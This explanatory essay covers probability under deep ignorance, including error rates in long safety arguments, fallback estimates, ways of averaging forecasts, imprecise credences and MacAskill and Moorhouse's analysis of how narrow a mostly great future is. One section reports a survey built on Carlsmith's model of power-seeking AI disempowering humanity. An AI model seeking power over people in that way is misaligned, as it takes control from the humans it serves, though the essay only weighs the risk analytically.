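Journals have retracted about 6 in 100,000 of the papers in MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical research. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model in which the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also estimate that hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1 to 2 percent of the time, even though a mistake can kill the patient. These rates don't apply directly to arguments about the future, and many errors don't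 change the conclusion. But the rates make it hard to believe that a long argument has less than one chance in a million of being wrong.

Physicists faced this problem when they assessed the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. Some people feared it could produce a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of the same. An influential analysis with about 30 steps put the risk below two in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the estimated risk.

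The safety case had a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had never destroyed the Earth, but nobody would be around to notice if they had. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years. When they corrected for it, they got a risk below one in a trillion per year, which still supported the conclusion that the collider was safe.

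*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who co-wrote a safety analysis for the later Large Hadron Collider in Geneva, spoke of still smaller probabilities, below 10⁻⁴⁰. If a calculation like that has any realistic chance of being wrong, almost all the remaining risk comes from the possibility of error.

Ord and colleagues look for flaws in an argument's theory, its model and its calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was flawed because the physics of his day did not include radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test knew the relevant physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. They expected a yield of at most 8 megatons and got 15.

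The model is usually the weakest part of an argument that counts possible futures. The arithmetic may be simple, but someone has to choose the space of possibilities and assume that the process spreads its outcomes over that space. Suppose a forecaster is 99 percent sure of the arithmetic, 80 percent sure of the space and, if the space is right, 50 percent sure that the process spreads its outcomes well enough. The forecaster's confidence in the whole argument is then 0.99 × 0.8 × 0.5, or about 40 percent, and the fallback estimate gets the remaining 60 percent of the weight.

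### What to fall back on

In the LessWrong post *The Prediction Hierarchy*, RobinZ (2010) describes how a bad fallback can make a lottery ticket look like a bargain. The ticket costs $1 and has one chance in 40 million of winning $1 million. A clever person might say that nobody can be 99.9999975 percent sure of any calculation, so we should be only 99.99 percent sure that the ticket will lose. That leaves a 0.01 percent chance of winning, which would make the ticket worth $100.

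The clever person assumes that the ticket wins whenever the calculation is wrong. RobinZ would instead fall back on a simpler estimate, such as the general knowledge that people who buy lottery tickets lose their money. Even by the clever person's own reasoning, buying a thousand tickets would be a bad deal. They have a 0.0025 percent chance of winning, which the clever person would again round up to 0.01 percent, paying $1,000 for a chance worth $100.

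One half can't be the fallback for every ticket, because the same doubt applies to all of them. In the game with 13,983,816 combinations, 10 percent doubt and a fallback of one half would give each combination about a 5 percent chance. These chances would add up to about 699,000, but they must add up to 1. If nothing distinguishes the combinations, each must have a fallback of 1/13,983,816, and doubt about the argument then doesn't change the chance. This holds even for someone who suspects that the machine is rigged but has no idea which combination the cheat prefers.

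Good futures are different because many people are trying to bring them about. If a counting argument fails because it ignored their efforts, the fallback should probably be well above the target share. If it fails because of a misplaced decimal point, the obvious fallback is the corrected share. In a related comment on the post, Toby Ord wrote that someone who doubts only a small correction in a calculation can still partly trust the rough result.

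We can also use several fallbacks in turn. An engineer designing a heat sink, in RobinZ's example, might use a detailed computer simulation first, then a simple formula with wider margins of error, then general knowledge about heat sinks. A forecaster could similarly start with the target share, fall back on a historical base rate, and use one half if that fails too. Suppose that these give one in a million, one in a thousand and one half, and that the forecaster has 90 percent trust in each of the first two. The result is

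0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.5 percent

The last fallback has a weight of only 1 percent but contributes about 98 percent of the answer, so anyone who ends a chain like this with a probability of one half should have a good reason.

The choice of fallback also explains a disagreement about the Large Hadron Collider. RobinZ compares the collider with technologies such as nuclear energy, which have only a small chance of devastating the planet, and concludes that it was reasonable to switch it on once the safety checks were done. Ord and colleagues set a stricter standard. If we would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the chance of killing all 6.5 billion people then alive would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety argument had only one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, the fallback would have to be below 0.15 percent. They saw no good argument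 for a fallback that low, but they gave none for a higher one.

Some critics thought this reasoning would forbid every action, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to do this, so holding on to it seems just as likely to be disastrous, and the fallback cancels out when the two choices are compared. They also concede that their own argument may be wrong. But even with a 90 percent chance that readers should take reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion report would still leave the probability of disaster at about one in ten million.

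Adding a second argument reduces the weight on the fallback if the two arguments can fail separately. Two independent arguments that each have a 10 percent chance of failing will both fail only 1 percent of the time, so a fallback of one half adds 0.5 percentage points to the estimate instead of 5. Counting possible AI goals and then counting possible arrangements of molecules wouldn't help much, because both arguments fail if the process that produces the future doesn't spread its outcomes across the possibilities.

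### Averaging over several spaces

A forecaster may also be unsure which space of possibilities to use, since different descriptions of the same ignorance can give the target different shares of the possibilities. Suppose one space gives the target a probability of one half, another gives it one in a million, and the forecaster trusts them equally. The arithmetic mean is about 25 percent.

The geometric mean of the odds gives a probability about 250 times lower. The odds are 1 to 1 in the first space and 1 to 999,999 in the second. We multiply 1 by 1/999,999 and take the square root, which gives odds of about 1 to 1,000, or a probability of 0.1 percent. With n estimates, we would take the nth root.

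The arithmetic mean is right if exactly one of the spaces describes the process and we don't know which. It is the same as the formula for doubt with 50 percent trust in each space. Suppose we toss a fair coin and then a second coin whose chance of heads is either 2 percent or 98 percent, each equally likely. We win if both coins land heads, so the chance of winning is either 1 or 49 percent. People who play many such games, each with a newly chosen second coin, will win about 25 percent of them. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, playing earns $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of about 9 percent, which would wrongly imply an average loss of about $11.

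People who prefer the geometric mean usually want to combine the opinions of experts who have each considered all the evidence. Suppose an outsider puts an event at 10 percent, and an insider puts it at either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. The arithmetic mean is about 5 percent in both cases, so the insider's choice between the two figures, which may reflect valuable information, barely affects it. The geometric mean is about 1 percent with the insider's higher figure and 0.3 percent with the lower one.

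The geometric mean has also done slightly better in practice. On 847 resolved Metaculus questions, it had a Brier score of 0.116, compared with 0.122 for the arithmetic mean. But those questions can't show how to combine two estimates that differ by a factor of millions, because people rarely disagree that much about an ordinary forecast.

*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, objects that taking the geometric mean of the odds, which is the same as averaging their logarithms, can give probabilities that don't add up to 100 percent. Suppose exactly one of A, B and C will happen, and each of three experts gives 50 percent to a different one and 25 percent to each of the other two. The method gives each event 32.5 percent, for a total of about 97 percent. A commenter suggested scaling the figures up to total 100 percent. The reply was that A's probability would then rise just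 because someone also asked about B and C.

Neither method works everywhere. In another comment, nine people give a lottery ticket a one in 100 million chance of winning, and a tenth gives it one in 10. The arithmetic mean is about one in 100, which is absurd. Someone replied with a case where the tenth person could be right. Ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a particular genetic sequence, and nine think it's tiny because the sequence is long. The tenth has looked up the sequence and found it in every known variant of the coronavirus. The numbers are about the same in both cases, so any formula that uses only the numbers will give about the same answer for both.

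If two experts have separate evidence, the right probability may lie outside the range of their estimates. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example in which both start at 50 percent and each finds independent evidence that lowers their estimate to 25 percent. Each piece of evidence counts 3 to 1 against the event, so together they count 9 to 1 against it, and the probability should be 10 percent. If both had started at 10 percent and risen to 25 percent, it should be 50 percent.

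Spaces of possibilities are rival assumptions, not experts who have gathered evidence, so the arithmetic mean suits them better, but someone still has to decide how much to trust each one. If we add nine more spaces that also give the target a one-in-a-million chance and weight all eleven equally, the mean drops from 25 to 4.5 percent. As with the extra powers of the cube's side, a new space should get weight only if it matches a way the future might come about. Someone who gives the target 25 percent therefore needs to think there is an even chance that the real process reaches it half the time.

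### One survey, four answers

The choice between these methods mattered a great deal in a debate about AI risk. In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, held an essay contest on the subject. One entrant surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI, using a six-step model of catastrophe that Carlsmith had published the year before. In one step, safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones, and in another, an AI seeking power disempowers nearly all of humanity. Multiplying the survey's central answers gave a risk of 18.7 percent, but the entrant's best estimate was 1.6 percent.

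To get the lower figure, the entrant built 5,000 artificial forecasts. For each one, the entrant took a randomly chosen respondent's answer to each of the six steps and multiplied the answers together. One low answer makes the product low however high the others are, because a probability can't exceed 100 percent. The risk came out below 3 percent in about half of the artificial forecasts and at 50 percent or more in about 5 percent of them.

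A calculation from the comments shows that the artificial forecasts don't support 1.6 percent as a betting probability. The essay gives a 7.6 percent chance that we live in a world where the risk is above 35 percent. Such worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7 percent, to the overall probability, so it can't be as low as 1.6 percent.

Drawing the steps from different people also removes any one person's general optimism or pessimism. Suppose Aida gives each of six steps 10 percent and Bjorn gives each 99 percent. Aida's overall figure is one in a million and Bjorn's is 94 percent, so the mean is 47 percent. If we instead draw each step at random from one of the two, the average product falls to 2.6 percent, because most draws combine some of Aida's low figures with some of Bjorn's high ones. Drawing the steps this way makes sense only if a person who is wrong about one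 step is no more or less likely to be wrong about the next.

The entrant later calculated the results without mixing people's answers.

| | Answers mixed between people | Each person's answers kept together |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |

Both choices matter, but the type of average matters more. The geometric mean is also sensitive to a few extreme answers. When the entrant removed the highest and lowest 10 percent of answers to each question, the geometric mean rose from 1.6 to about 7 percent.

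The entrant defended the geometric mean as the better default but thought the spread of the forecasts mattered more than any average. Suppose houses in a neighbourhood have a 10 percent chance of catching fire each year, and a buyer learns that one electrician's houses have a 50 percent chance and all the others have 1 percent. The best plan is to find out who wired the house, because the dangerous houses need new wiring and the safe ones need almost nothing. This is a good reason to report the spread, but a buyer who must insure the house before finding out should still use the arithmetic mean.

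### Giving a range

Some philosophers think that a person with very little evidence shouldn't have a single precise credence. They represent the person's opinion by a set of probability distributions, which they call an imprecise credence. If the distributions give a statement probabilities ranging from 0.2 to 0.7, the person's credence in it is that whole range.

With a set of distributions, nobody has to choose a single partition. For the factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres, the set can include one distribution that is even over length, one over area and one over volume. The probability of a side under 1 centimetre then ranges from 1/8 to 1/2. Someone who describes the cubes by volume can hold the same set as someone who describes them by length.

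The philosopher James Joyce argues that a single probability is often more precise than the evidence justifies. Suppose we know nothing about a coin's bias and treat every bias as equally likely, as Laplace did. In 100 tosses, every number of heads from 0 to 100 then has the same probability, 1/101. We would have to believe that the chance of fewer than 17 heads is exactly 17/101, slightly more than the chance of rolling a one with a fair die. Joyce finds it odd that total ignorance about a coin should support such a precise comparison.

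A set of distributions contains more information than the highest and lowest probabilities it gives for an outcome. For example, every distribution for the cubes makes "under 1 centimetre" less likely than "under 1.5 centimetres", so a person can be sure of that comparison while being unsure of both probabilities.

However, a wide range of probabilities may not help with a decision. If a good outcome has a probability somewhere between one in a million and one half, a $1 ticket that pays $100 if it happens is worth between a hundredth of a cent and $50. One could judge every choice by its worst case across the set of distributions, but that would mean refusing to pay $1 for the ticket even if all but one of them strongly favoured buying it.

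A range from 0 to 1 creates a worse problem, because it may never narrow. Suppose some evidence multiplies the odds of the target by 1,000. For any final odds, some distribution in the set started with odds a thousand times lower, so the range after the evidence is still 0 to 1. Susanna Rinard, who defends sets of distributions, rejects this extreme range partly because it can make learning impossible.

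Evidence can update a narrower set of distributions, but the range of probabilities may still get wider. If the range starts at one in a million to one half, the same evidence changes it to about 0.1 to 99.9 percent. The evidence strongly favours the target under every distribution, although someone looking only at the width of the range might think it had increased our ignorance.

### A toss that makes the odds less clear

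Roger White, who defended the principle of indifference against the cube example, described a stranger case, known as dilation. A friend knows whether bloxors are greeblic, and you have no idea. The friend takes a fair coin, writes the true answer on the heads side and the false answer on the tails side, then paints over the original markings. Before the toss, your credence in heads is one half, and your credence that bloxors are greeblic is a wide range, say 0.1 to 0.9.

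The coin lands with "greeblic" facing up, so it has landed heads if bloxors are greeblic and tails if they aren't. You must now have the same credence in heads as in bloxors being greeblic. Updating each distribution in the set leaves its probability that bloxors are greeblic unchanged, so your credence in heads spreads from one half to the range from 0.1 to 0.9.

The same thing would have happened if the coin had landed the other way. You could have known before the toss that you would give up your credence of one half whatever you saw, which seems a strange effect for evidence to have. White takes this as a reason to reject imprecise credences. A person who had started with a credence of exactly one half in both statements would have kept it.

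Joyce accepts that the range should widen. If bloxors are probably greeblic, seeing "greeblic" is evidence for heads, and if they probably aren't, it is evidence for tails. You don't know which, so you can't tell how the evidence bears on the coin. In his view, someone who stays at one half has assumed that the two effects balance.

That is a reasonable account of the evidence, but it has a practical drawback. Someone who would accept a good bet on heads before looking may refuse it afterwards, whichever side they see, and might even prefer not to look.

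### What bets can reveal

A person's choices may seem to show that they have a single number after all. In a 2026 online discussion of counting arguments, one participant suggested that we might not be able to assign a probability to an AI's goals under deep ignorance. A commenter offered an imaginary bet about a separate world where somebody builds superintelligence. You win $1 billion if the superintelligence doesn't kill everyone there and pay one cent if it does. The commenter thought that refusing the bet would be absurd and that accepting it implies a probability distribution.

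Accepting the bet implies only that someone puts the chance of survival above about one in 100 billion, the point where the bet breaks even. Someone whose range runs from one in a million to one half can accept without hesitation, because the bet is worth about $1,000 even at the bottom of the range. The participant replied that they would avoid bets near even odds but become more willing to bet as the odds moved further from even, as someone with a range would.

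To infer someone's exact credence from their bets, we would need a price at which they switch from buying a bet to selling it, but people often leave a gap. Someone might bet on an event only if the price implies a probability below 1 percent, and against it only if the price implies more than 10 percent. *Average probabilities, not log odds* points out that this person may still have a single credence. They could leave the gap because another person's willingness to bet may be a sign that the other person knows something. And if the bettor's own sense of the odds is a bit unreliable, even an ignorant opponent can profit by accepting only the bets where the bettor has made a mistake in the opponent's favour.

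Adam Elga, a philosopher at Princeton, has an argument that doesn't require anyone to name a price. Suppose that you are offered two bets, one straight after the other, and know that both are coming:

- You win $15 if bloxors are greeblic and lose $10 if they aren't.
- You lose $10 if bloxors are greeblic and win $15 if they aren't.

Taking both bets guarantees a profit of $5. But if your credence is a range from 0.1 to 0.8, each bet is unfavourable at some values in that range, and a rule that lets you refuse any such bet lets you refuse both. Elga thinks refusing both is plainly irrational. A person with a single credence always has reason to take at least one, because the first bet is favourable above 0.4 and the second below 0.6.

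Rinard uses the same fact to defend sets of distributions. On her view, an action is definitely wrong if it is wrong under every distribution in the set, but if it is wrong under only some of them, there may be no fact about whether it is permissible. Refusing both of Elga's bets is wrong under every distribution, so it is definitely irrational, even though it may be indeterminate whether you should take the first bet considered alone.

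Her rule avoids the loss in Elga's example, but it doesn't determine what a person should do in a single choice when an option is best under some of their distributions but not others. Whether this matters depends on the decision. Suppose the chance of a disaster is somewhere between one in a million and one half. A precaution that is worth taking whenever the chance is above one in ten million is worth taking under every distribution. If it is worth taking only when the chance is above 1 percent, the range isn't enough to decide, and the people in charge will have to look for more evidence or decide how much they trust the argument for one in a million.

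## How likely is a mostly great future if few possible futures are mostly great?

Anyone who argues from a small target to a low probability has to decide how much weight each possibility gets, then ask whether anything steers the outcome towards the target. The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse took on these two tasks in a pair of essays in August 2025. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), they argue that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of what humanity could achieve if it survives. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), they argue that such futures are less unlikely than this makes them sound. (Forethought is the research organisation that published both essays.)

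### Defining the target

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure every future against a "best feasible future", one so good that only one future in 10,000 would be better. They call a future a "eutopia" if it has at least 90 percent of the best feasible future's value, and "mostly great" if it has at least 50 percent.

They define these percentages through gambles. Extinction has a value of 0 and the best feasible future has a value of 1. A future has a value of 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between those two. So someone who denies that a future is mostly great is saying that the coin toss would be better.

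That is hard to accept about some futures. In a "common-sense utopia", 100 billion wonderfully happy people live in freedom and peace, with nature restored and very little animal suffering. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the first essay, compares a guarantee of this future with a gamble that has a 10 percent chance of the best possible future and a 90 percent chance of extinction within a few hundred years. The authors' intuition strongly favours the guarantee, but they end up thinking it is wrong. Even if it is right, it only implies that the value of the common-sense utopia is above 0.1.

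Moorhouse and MacAskill measure the size of the target by probability, not by counting arrangements of molecules. They weight each future by how likely it would be if humanity survived but nobody made a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best outcomes. They suggest that the target is narrow if mostly great futures get less than about 1 percent of this weight.

The share of possible futures that are mostly great is then the probability of reaching one, but only if few people try. Suppose that share is 0.1 percent, the chance of a serious effort is 20 percent, and such an effort succeeds 30 percent of the time. The overall chance of a mostly great future is 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.3, or about 6.1 percent. If the share were one in a million, the overall chance would fall only to about 6.0 percent.

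### Multiplying the factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill think a society could lose most of its potential value without anyone in it noticing. It might treat vast numbers of digital minds as mere software, or keep its population small when a larger one would have been far better. It might also fill the galaxy with beings who feel bliss but have no friendships or knowledge, which would be a loss if those matter too.

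To show how one such mistake could remove most of the future's value, they suggest treating that value as the product of several factors, each scored from 0 to 1. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, the collected edition of the essays, gives six example scores: 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The scores average 0.78, but their product is only 0.02.

Suppose the scores are independent and each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. With two factors, we can picture the scores as the coordinates of a random point in a square with sides of length 1. The product exceeds 0.5 only in one corner of the square, which has an area of ½ − ½ ln 2, or about 0.15. With N factors, the chance is

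1 − ½ (1 + L + L²/2! + … + Lᴺ⁻¹/(N − 1)!), where L = ln 2 ≈ 0.693

| Factors | Average value | Chance that the product exceeds 0.5 | Product at the 99.99th percentile | Chance of at least half of that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 15% | 0.99 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 3.3% | 0.92 | 4.5% |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.08% | 0.64 | 0.6% |
| 13 | 0.0001 | 1 in 1.4 trillion | 0.03 | 0.05% |

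In the last column, "mostly great" means half as good as the best feasible future rather than half as good as perfection, which is closer to the essays' definition. The best feasible future also gets worse as the number of factors grows. On this definition, the chance can never fall below one in 10,000, because at least that share of futures are as good as the best feasible one.

These results depend on the scores being independent. If all five scores were equal, the product would exceed 0.5 whenever the shared score was above 0.87, which happens 13 percent of the time. A common cause that raises all five scores can have a similar effect. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a society reasons well enough to score at least 0.9 on every factor. The value of its future would then be at least 0.9⁵, or 0.59, so a mostly great future would have a probability of at least 10 percent. Nate Silver's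 six stages were linked in the same way, because they all depended on the candidate's strength.

The results also depend on multiplying the scores. If value is instead their average, the chance of exceeding 0.5 is 50 percent however many factors there are, and a society with five good scores and one terrible one would be doing well. Moorhouse and MacAskill defend multiplication by analogy with a person's life. Someone who does well in every respect except for severe depression may be closer in wellbeing to a typical person than to people with the best lives. The analogy makes multiplication plausible for some factors, but a world that is slightly too unequal may lose only a little value.

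Spreading each score evenly from 0 to 1 applies the principle of indifference again. If each score were instead equally likely to be anywhere from 0.8 to 1, the product of five factors would be above 0.5 about 86 percent of the time. The number of factors also depends partly on how the issues are divided. The table's last row has 13 because *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* lists 13 issues that a future society could get wrong, but another writer could merge some of them or add more. The authors call the calculation a toy model, and it shows how a target could be narrow but doesn't establish that a mostly great future is a narrow target.

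### Fussy and easygoing views

The share of possible futures that are mostly great also depends on what is valuable. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if very few futures are mostly great according to it, and "easygoing" if many are.

If value grows in proportion to the resources used well, few possible futures are mostly great. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and left the other galaxies empty would get one 20-billionth of the available value. A mostly great future would also have to use the resources in nearly the best way. The authors suspect that the best uses produce far more value than almost all others, as the most intense joys seem to far exceed ordinary ones.

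They support this in a footnote by saying that the vast majority of possible uses of resources have essentially no value. MacAskill and Guive Assadi later rejected that kind of support in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). Using Carlsmith's example of car factories, they point out that likely uses are a minuscule fraction of possible ones. They are agnostic about whether the best use is more than a thousand times as good as nearly all other likely uses. The first essay needs a much smaller gap, because a use 40 percent as good as the best falls short of mostly great.

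An upper limit on value can make a mostly great future easier to reach. If a common-sense utopia around one star gets more than halfway to the limit, a civilisation could waste almost everything else and still have a mostly great future. The limit may not help if it applies to the whole universe and the universe contains many other civilisations. Humanity can then change the total value only slightly, and over such a small range, value is again roughly proportional to resources.

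If the limit applies only to the difference that humanity makes, it matters a lot how bad things are counted. Suppose we add up the good and the bad separately, with the same limit on each. Suppose also that a civilisation spreads across 10²² stars and uses one star system's worth of its resources in a way that produces suffering instead of happiness. If one system's worth of good gets halfway to the upper limit, one system's worth of bad gets halfway to the lower one. With an upper limit of 1, the total can't be above 0.5, however good the other systems are.

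A view is easygoing if it subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that, on such a view, a tiny change in the balance between enormous amounts of good and bad could turn a future no better than extinction into a eutopia. Their further point that such views are a small share of the possible views adds nothing to this objection, because the number of moral theories of a given kind is no guide to how much credence that kind deserves.

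Someone unsure which view is right can average a future's value across the views, but the result depends on how they compare the stakes on each view. In one of the authors' examples, a common-sense utopia has a value of 0.0001 on a view that puts no limit on value and 0.8 on each of two views that do. With equal credence in all three, the average is 0.53, so the utopia barely counts as mostly great. This assumes that the difference between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on every view. If it matters ten times as much on the view without a limit, the average falls to 0.13. The authors think that view should get more weight, though they call such comparisons "very thorny".

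### Convergence

An outcome that occupies a small part of the possible futures can still be likely if something steers towards it, as designers did with powered flight. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill look for something that could steer humanity towards a mostly great future. The simplest possibility is that most people with power come to understand what makes a future good, and want to bring one about because it is good.

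They think a mostly great future is unlikely in this case. People now agree that health and wealth are good, but both help with almost any goal, and the agreement may disappear once everyone has plenty of them. People have also done very little moral reflection, and their views may move further apart as they do more. Similarly, two people who each walk ten metres from the same spot will still be close together, but after 100 miles they could be very far apart.

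Their main argument is meant to hold whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, the correct view may strike most people as alien, and those who learn it may not care enough to act on it. If there are none, people's considered values depend on where they start and how they choose to reflect. Two people might both conclude that only pleasure matters and still disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of mind produce them most efficiently. Because so few futures would be mostly great by either person's standards, one person's ideal future could be nearly worthless to the other.

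Much greater wealth could make people more generous, since the desire for personal comforts runs out sooner than the desire to do good. So far, though, billionaires give away only about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of the $800 billion that their roughly $16 trillion would earn at a 5 percent return. Even people who give generously may give to the wrong things.

### Bargains and threats

The authors are more hopeful about a future in which only some people aim at what is best and they trade with everyone else. A rich collector with only a tiny fraction of the world's wealth can acquire most of the Roman coins that show Julius Caesar, because other people care less about them. Similarly, people who want a common-sense utopia could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to a minority who want as much happiness as possible, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted.

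The authors allow for a minority as small as about one person in a million, or some 8,000 of the 8 billion people alive today. Its members still need some power to bargain with. If ten people picked at random controlled everything, the chance that any of them belonged to the minority would be only one in 100,000. The authors therefore count concentrated power as a major obstacle.

Trade also helps much less when both sides want as many resources as possible for different purposes. Two groups that worship different gods may care about the same temples and have little to offer each other. If people with the right view start with 10 percent of the resources and nobody can find a use that satisfies both sides, the future will be worth about 0.1 on that view.

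Threats can make bargaining harmful. For example, someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless an animal lover hands over resources. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill's rough personal estimate is that suffering should count 4 to 10 times as much as happiness. Suppose people spend 5 percent of all resources on carrying out threats and use the rest perfectly. If a perfect future is worth 1, this one is worth 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75 at a weight of 4, but only 0.45 at a weight of 10, which is no longer mostly great.

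The authors think humanity could reach a mostly great future without anyone aiming at it only if self-interest and the overall good were more closely linked than they probably are. Animals did evolve wings without planning to, and people who pursued their own wealth made the world richer. But people have little selfish reason to create happy strangers, for example, and may have selfish reasons to create miserable servants.

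### From a narrow target to a number

MacAskill wrote in *What We Owe the Future* that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1 percent of what it could be. The arguments about convergence and trade first raised his estimate to close to 10 percent, and further analysis lowered it to between 5 and 10 percent. He still considered the target narrow, but his estimate rose at least fivefold once he thought about what might steer humanity towards it.

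These averages don't determine the chance of a mostly great future. If the average is 10 percent, every surviving future could be worth 0.1, so that none is mostly great, or one in five could be worth 0.5 and the rest nothing. If no future is worse than extinction, the chance can't be above 20 percent, because a higher chance would raise the average above 10 percent. For an average of 5 percent, the chance can't be above 10 percent. If some futures are worse than extinction, the chance could be higher.

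*The Basic Case for Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2026) uses an average like this to compare two ways of improving the future. It approximates the expected value of the future as S × F, where S is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe this century that destroys nearly all value, and F is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one.

Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) gives an example with S = 0.8 and F = 0.1. Removing all risk of catastrophe would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 percent of the value of the best feasible future. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent, which is 36 times as much. Raising F from 0.1 to 0.125 would add as much as removing all the risk.

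The factor is the odds of survival multiplied by the odds against full value, here 4 × 9 = 36. It rises to 361 if S is 0.95 and F is 0.05, and to 9,801 if S is 0.99 and F is 0.01. If S stays at 0.8, the factor drops to 4 when F is 0.5 and to 1 when F is 0.8. A person with an easygoing moral view, which implies a higher F, could therefore accept the formula and reach the opposite priority.

The factor also compares complete solutions and does not account for how hard they are to achieve. MacAskill thinks this is the strongest argument against his position. He suspects that progress is harder to make on improving the futures in which humanity survives, so he puts work on the two problems only "in the same ballpark" of priority.

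### A threshold in a continuum

People who divide futures into great ones and failures may overlook everything in between. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb, called maxipok, that people acting for the good of the world should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any that avoids existential catastrophe. He wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones.

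In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi describe a choice in which Maxipok gives the wrong answer. A world government could reduce the risk of extinction from 1 percent to zero, but its authoritarian control would permanently make the future 5 percent worse. Maxipok favours the government because it removes the risk of extinction. But the government lowers the expected value of the future from 99 percent to 95 percent of what it would be if free survival were certain.

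They expect a continuum because different groups may divide the universe's resources between them. If one group uses its share in the best way and the others don't, the future's value depends on that share, which could be any size. Uncertainty has a similar effect, because a forecaster who gives some credence to a two-peaked forecast and some to a smoother one puts substantial probability on outcomes in the middle. *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution*, a short online essay, gives a similar forecast about AI, based on the expectation that the future will remain a compromise between many people and groups.

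Dividing control of resources can greatly change the chance of a mostly great future without changing the expected value. Suppose that whoever controls some resources has a 10 percent chance of using them perfectly and otherwise wastes them. If one ruler controls everything, the chance of a mostly great future is 10 percent. If ten groups have equal shares and choose independently, at least five of them must choose well, and the chance is about 0.16 percent. With 100 groups, it is practically zero. The expected value is 0.1 in all three cases, so someone who looked only at the chance of crossing the threshold would prefer the single ruler for no good reason.

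Moorhouse and MacAskill write in *No Easy Eutopia* that there is "nothing magical" about the threshold, and that going from 10 to 20 percent of the best feasible value is worth as much as going from 45 to 55. Moorhouse has warned that measuring futures as fractions can make good ones sound barren. A common-sense utopia with a value of 0.0001 would still contain 100 billion wonderfully happy people. Some readers defended Bostrom by pointing out that he offered maxipok only as a rule of thumb, which can be useful even if it sometimes fails.

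### Aiming high or improving steadily

The essays compare humanity's task to sailing to an uninhabited island, which is easier if the island is large and near or if the crew can navigate well. In an online discussion in April 2026, a reader agreed that the island is small but objected to the comparison. The reader argued that society is already at sea and that some parts of the sea are better than others. Since the essays present missing the island as likely, the reader suggested that it might be wiser to improve the ship so that it reliably moves into better waters.

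Moorhouse agreed that the comparison could mislead, because it implies that everything short of the island is failure and leaves out how well life goes during the voyage. He also thought that the plan most likely to produce a great future could plausibly have a lower expected value than other plans. An example might be a plan to concentrate all power in one place and hope that the ruler chooses well.

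Suppose the best feasible future has a value of 1, the future is on course for a value of 0.2, and steady reform would raise that to 0.22. A gamble has a 15 percent chance of producing the best feasible future and otherwise leads to a value of 0.05. Its expected value is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.05, or about 0.19, so reform is better even though it has no chance of producing a mostly great future. If the gamble had a 25 percent chance of success, its expected value would be about 0.29, and it would be better than reform.

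Moorhouse said that he and MacAskill think it usually helps to ask whether an action makes great futures more likely, as a shortcut to finding the action with the highest expected value. They do not recommend taking whatever course makes a great future most likely. Even the action with the highest expected value may be wrong to take, because people can have moral reasons not to gamble with everyone's future. Moorhouse hopes that aiming high and improving steadily will mostly involve the same actions in practice, such as preventing a few people from seizing power.

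MacAskill also says in *Introducing Better Futures* that committing to one vision of the ideal future today would be a great mistake, because we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like. He would rather aim for viatopia, his term for a condition in which the risk of catastrophe is very low, many moral views can flourish and society can still choose among many futures.

The reader replied with a problem from the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who wrote that the nearest improvement sometimes lies in the opposite direction from the best possible society. People then have to choose between a gain they can be fairly sure of and a better society they may never reach.
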